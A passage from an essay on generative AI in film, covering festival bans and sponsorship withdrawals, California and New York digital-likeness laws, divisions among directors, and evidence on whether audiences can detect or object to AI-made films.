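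The Writers Guild of America East took firmer action against Urbanworld, a New York festival of Black and multicultural films, after its founder, Stacy Spikes, decided to add films made with AI tools. In a letter to staff and supporters, he wrote that the guild had "withdrawn its sponsorship and participation in this year's festival", according to RightsTech's *Writers Guild Withdraws Support From Film Festival Over A.I* (2026).

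Spikes defended the decision, telling Blex Media that new work deserves a chance to be seen and that Urbanworld will show little of it if audiences dislike it. The guild's withdrawal was consistent with its principles, but it hurt a festival that helps film-makers whom studios have often overlooked, while no studio lost anything. Urbanworld also had other backers, including the Directors Guild, a sponsor since 2000 according to DGA's *2025 Urbanworld Filmmakers Reception*.

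Tribeca, a larger New York festival, showed the fully AI-generated feature *Dreams of Violets* on 10 June. The film dramatizes the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January 2026. In its announcement, *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), the production company Fountain 0 called it the first live-action feature of its kind at a major festival. Ash Koosha made most of it at night over two months, and the company put the cost at $2,000, compared with $2 million or more for a similar independent film.

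That comparison omits Koosha's labor and the technology that the brothers behind the film had already developed in part. Paying Koosha even $5,000 for the two months would have more than tripled the budget. The film also displaced little work for actors or crew, since nobody could safely have staged these scenes in Tehran. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, notes that the events took place during a near-total communications blackout. Critics of AI would more easily object to a studio comedy made the same way.

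Smaller festivals have been stricter. Lang (2026) reports in *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards 'In Waves'* that the festival will ban generative AI films from its 2027 call for entries. One of its short-film awards can qualify a film for the Oscars, so the ban removes one route to a nomination. In *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI*, Gaur (2026) asked three festivals what limits they set on AI. Vaughn (2026) reports in *Cinema St. Louis adopts new AI policy following community debate* that Cinema St. Louis adopted its first AI policy in August after months of argument over an AI-generated short.

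These decisions affect independent animators and short-film makers much more than Netflix, which can release a series without any festival's approval.

### Likeness laws in California and New York

SAG-AFTRA also backed state laws on digital likenesses. Unlike a festival rule, they apply to companies that have never signed a union contract.

| Law | Took effect | What it does | What it leaves alone |
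|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602 | January 2025 | Makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a replica do a performer's work, describes the uses too vaguely, and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it | Clauses with a reasonably specific description, or that a lawyer or union negotiated |
| California AB 1836 | January 2025 | Requires consent from the rights holders to use a dead performer's replica in a film or recording, with damages of at least $10,000 | Satire, news and many documentary or biographical uses |
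| New York S7676B | January 2025 | Sets limits on replica clauses much like those in AB 2602 | Clauses with a reasonably specific description, or that a lawyer or union negotiated |
| New York S8391 | December 2025 | Requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness | Living performers |
| New York S8420-A | June 2026 | Requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones | Advertisements for films and series that use the synthetic performer in the same way |

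The two laws on replica clauses do little for actors on studio films, because the union contract already requires a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used. They do more for an actor who signs a bad contract for a non-union film without a lawyer. The union used legislation to protect people it could not reach by bargaining. That is an achievement, but the laws have little effect on how much AI the studios use.

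The laws on dead performers also regulate AI without stopping it. Kilmer's family consented to *As Deep as the Grave*, so they have few legal grounds to object to it. A studio that wants to revive a star whose heirs refuse faces a much greater legal obstacle.

The advertising law comes closest to a general rule on synthetic performers, but it only requires disclosure. Under its exemption, a trailer featuring Tilly Norwood would not need a label if Tilly played the same role in the film. None of the five laws restricts a generated street, army or collapsing building unless it includes a recognizable person.

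### A divided profession

Some of the most admired film-makers reject AI. In May 2026, Guillermo del Toro, who had said he would rather die than use it, attacked the idea that an app can make art, Outlook India reported. But other directors of similar standing disagree.

Martin Scorsese has urged film-makers to be open to the evolution of cinema, and George Lucas has said there is nothing anyone can do about AI, according to Фильм Про. Reese Witherspoon drew criticism for a post in which she announced that "the AI revolution has begun" and promised to learn about it, partly because women's jobs are more exposed to automation. Peter Jackson told an audience at Cannes that AI was a special effect like any other, according to TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes*.

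Soderbergh has the most developed argument. He believes his Lennon documentary is better with its generated images, and that critics would have reacted differently if he had spent $2.5 million and two years making the same images with conventional effects. He is probably right about the reaction, but the critics also object to the loss of work, and the conventional version would have paid effects artists for two years if anyone had financed it. Soderbergh told Newsday that he doesn't yet know where his own line is.

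The people with the most to lose tend to be less relaxed about AI. In June the Art Directors Guild, whose members design sets and draw storyboards, called Scorsese's support for AI "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema" (Lindsay, 2026, *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*). Netflix's partners already use AI in production design. Scorsese can adopt AI without endangering his career, but an illustrator whose drawings he no longer needs may have to find another line of work.

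This split weakens refusal as a tactic. Suppose a studio wants to make a film with a lot of generated footage and is considering ten suitable directors. If nine refuse, the studio hires the tenth. The nine have lost a job, and the film still goes ahead, perhaps a little later or with a weaker director. A strike avoids this problem because workers refuse together.

Famous supporters also make AI more respectable. A young director who objects to an AI-generated crowd has to explain to a producer why a first feature shouldn't use a tool that Soderbergh accepts. At Cannes, the actor Demi Moore, a juror, called fighting AI "a battle we will lose". Another juror, the screenwriter Paul Laverty, disagreed at the same press conference, according to No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI*. Moore's prediction could help bring about that defeat, since people are less willing to give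 up work for a protest they expect to fail.

AI can also replace actors who refuse a role. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, turned to AI performers for the crime film *Three Guns at Dawn* after Black actors rejected the roles, according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI* (2026). The actors objected to the lack of good Black characters in the story, not to AI. Jack (2026) reports in *Black Actors Said No. Antoine Fuqua Left. Paul Schrader Turned to AI* that the director Antoine Fuqua later left the project. In the past, a film-maker whom enough actors turned down had to change the script or abandon it. Schrader's plan is only one project, but it threatens the influence actors had by refusing roles.

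In December 2025 the British actors' union Equity asked more than 7,000 film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Turnout was 75%, and 99% of voters said yes, so about three quarters of those eligible supported refusal. The ballot was not legally binding, and voting yes is easier than refusing a scan on set. But Equity later won AI protections for these performers, and the threat may well have helped.

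Scanning suits this tactic because the producer needs the actor's cooperation. Actors have no such leverage over a generated landscape, nor do costume designers over a generated costume. Many film-makers fall somewhere between del Toro and Soderbergh. The Playlist reported that Danny Boyle, for example, defended using AI in the film *Ink* but said it shouldn't replace jobs. Boyle and Soderbergh can support a campaign for consent but would not support one for total refusal.

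### What audiences can tell

Audiences could put more pressure on studios than directors can, because studios depend on audiences to buy tickets and subscriptions. Фильм Про reports that the industry is far more ready to use AI than viewers are to watch the results. But viewers who dislike AI in principle may still watch a film made with it, and they can only avoid such films if they know which ones used it.

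Many Americans doubt that they can recognize AI-made media. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. In the survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The questions covered media in general, so the answers are better evidence of a wish for honesty than of reluctance to watch a film made with AI.

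*The Brutalist* shows how easily AI can go unnoticed. The film premiered in September 2024, but the argument over its Hungarian dialogue began four months later, after its editor described using AI to improve the pronunciation. Adrien Brody still won the Oscar for best actor after that, so evidently too few Academy members held the AI against him to prevent it.

*Dreams of Violets* is at the other extreme. TheWrap's reviewer found its limitations "impossible to ignore", including stiff movement, generic expressions and muddy dialogue. The film's executive producer claimed that a prominent independent producer had watched it without realizing it was made with AI. We should treat that anecdote with some suspicion because the executive producer was promoting the film. The reviewer also knew about the AI beforehand and was probably looking for flaws.

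*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments in which people valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they could not distinguish it from human work. The experiments did not include feature films, where a good story and a favourite actor might matter more than a label. But if film audiences react similarly, this would help explain why Netflix has named so few of its AI-assisted titles.

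Viewing figures cannot show whether audiences object to AI while studios disclose so little about their use of it. *Happy Gilmore 2* had 46.7 million views in its first three days on Netflix in July 2025. In October, Netflix told shareholders that it had used AI to make actors in the film look younger. The film's success shows that the effect did not put viewers off, but most of them had no chance to object to the use of AI.

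Films that advertise their AI are a poor test for the opposite reason. *Run to the West* failed with audiences, but it also had bad reviews, and plenty of badly reviewed films without AI fail too. *Dreams of Violets* has hardly been tested with the public. Its makers pointed to a review-site page that would collect audience reactions, but in July 2026 the film's Rotten Tomatoes page showed one critic's review and no audience ratings.

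A better experiment would show similar viewers the same trailer, tell only half of them about the AI, and record who bought a ticket. A streaming service could run a similar test cheaply by showing an AI label to some subscribers and counting how many pressed play, but it would have to be willing to publish an unwelcome result.

Some distributors hope that advertising the absence of AI will help sell films. The Mise en Scène Company, based in London, introduced a "No AI Used" label for its films in 2026. Its chief executive, Paul Yates, told McTaggart that the distinction was "starting to matter commercially", but he gave no sales figures and has a financial interest in the claim. Frémaux has similarly compared such films to organic wine.

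A label like that would let viewers who dislike AI choose films made without it, even if other studios didn't disclose their use of it. Someone would have to verify the label, because a director might honestly promise that a film contains no AI without knowing that an effects company used it to clean up twelve shots.
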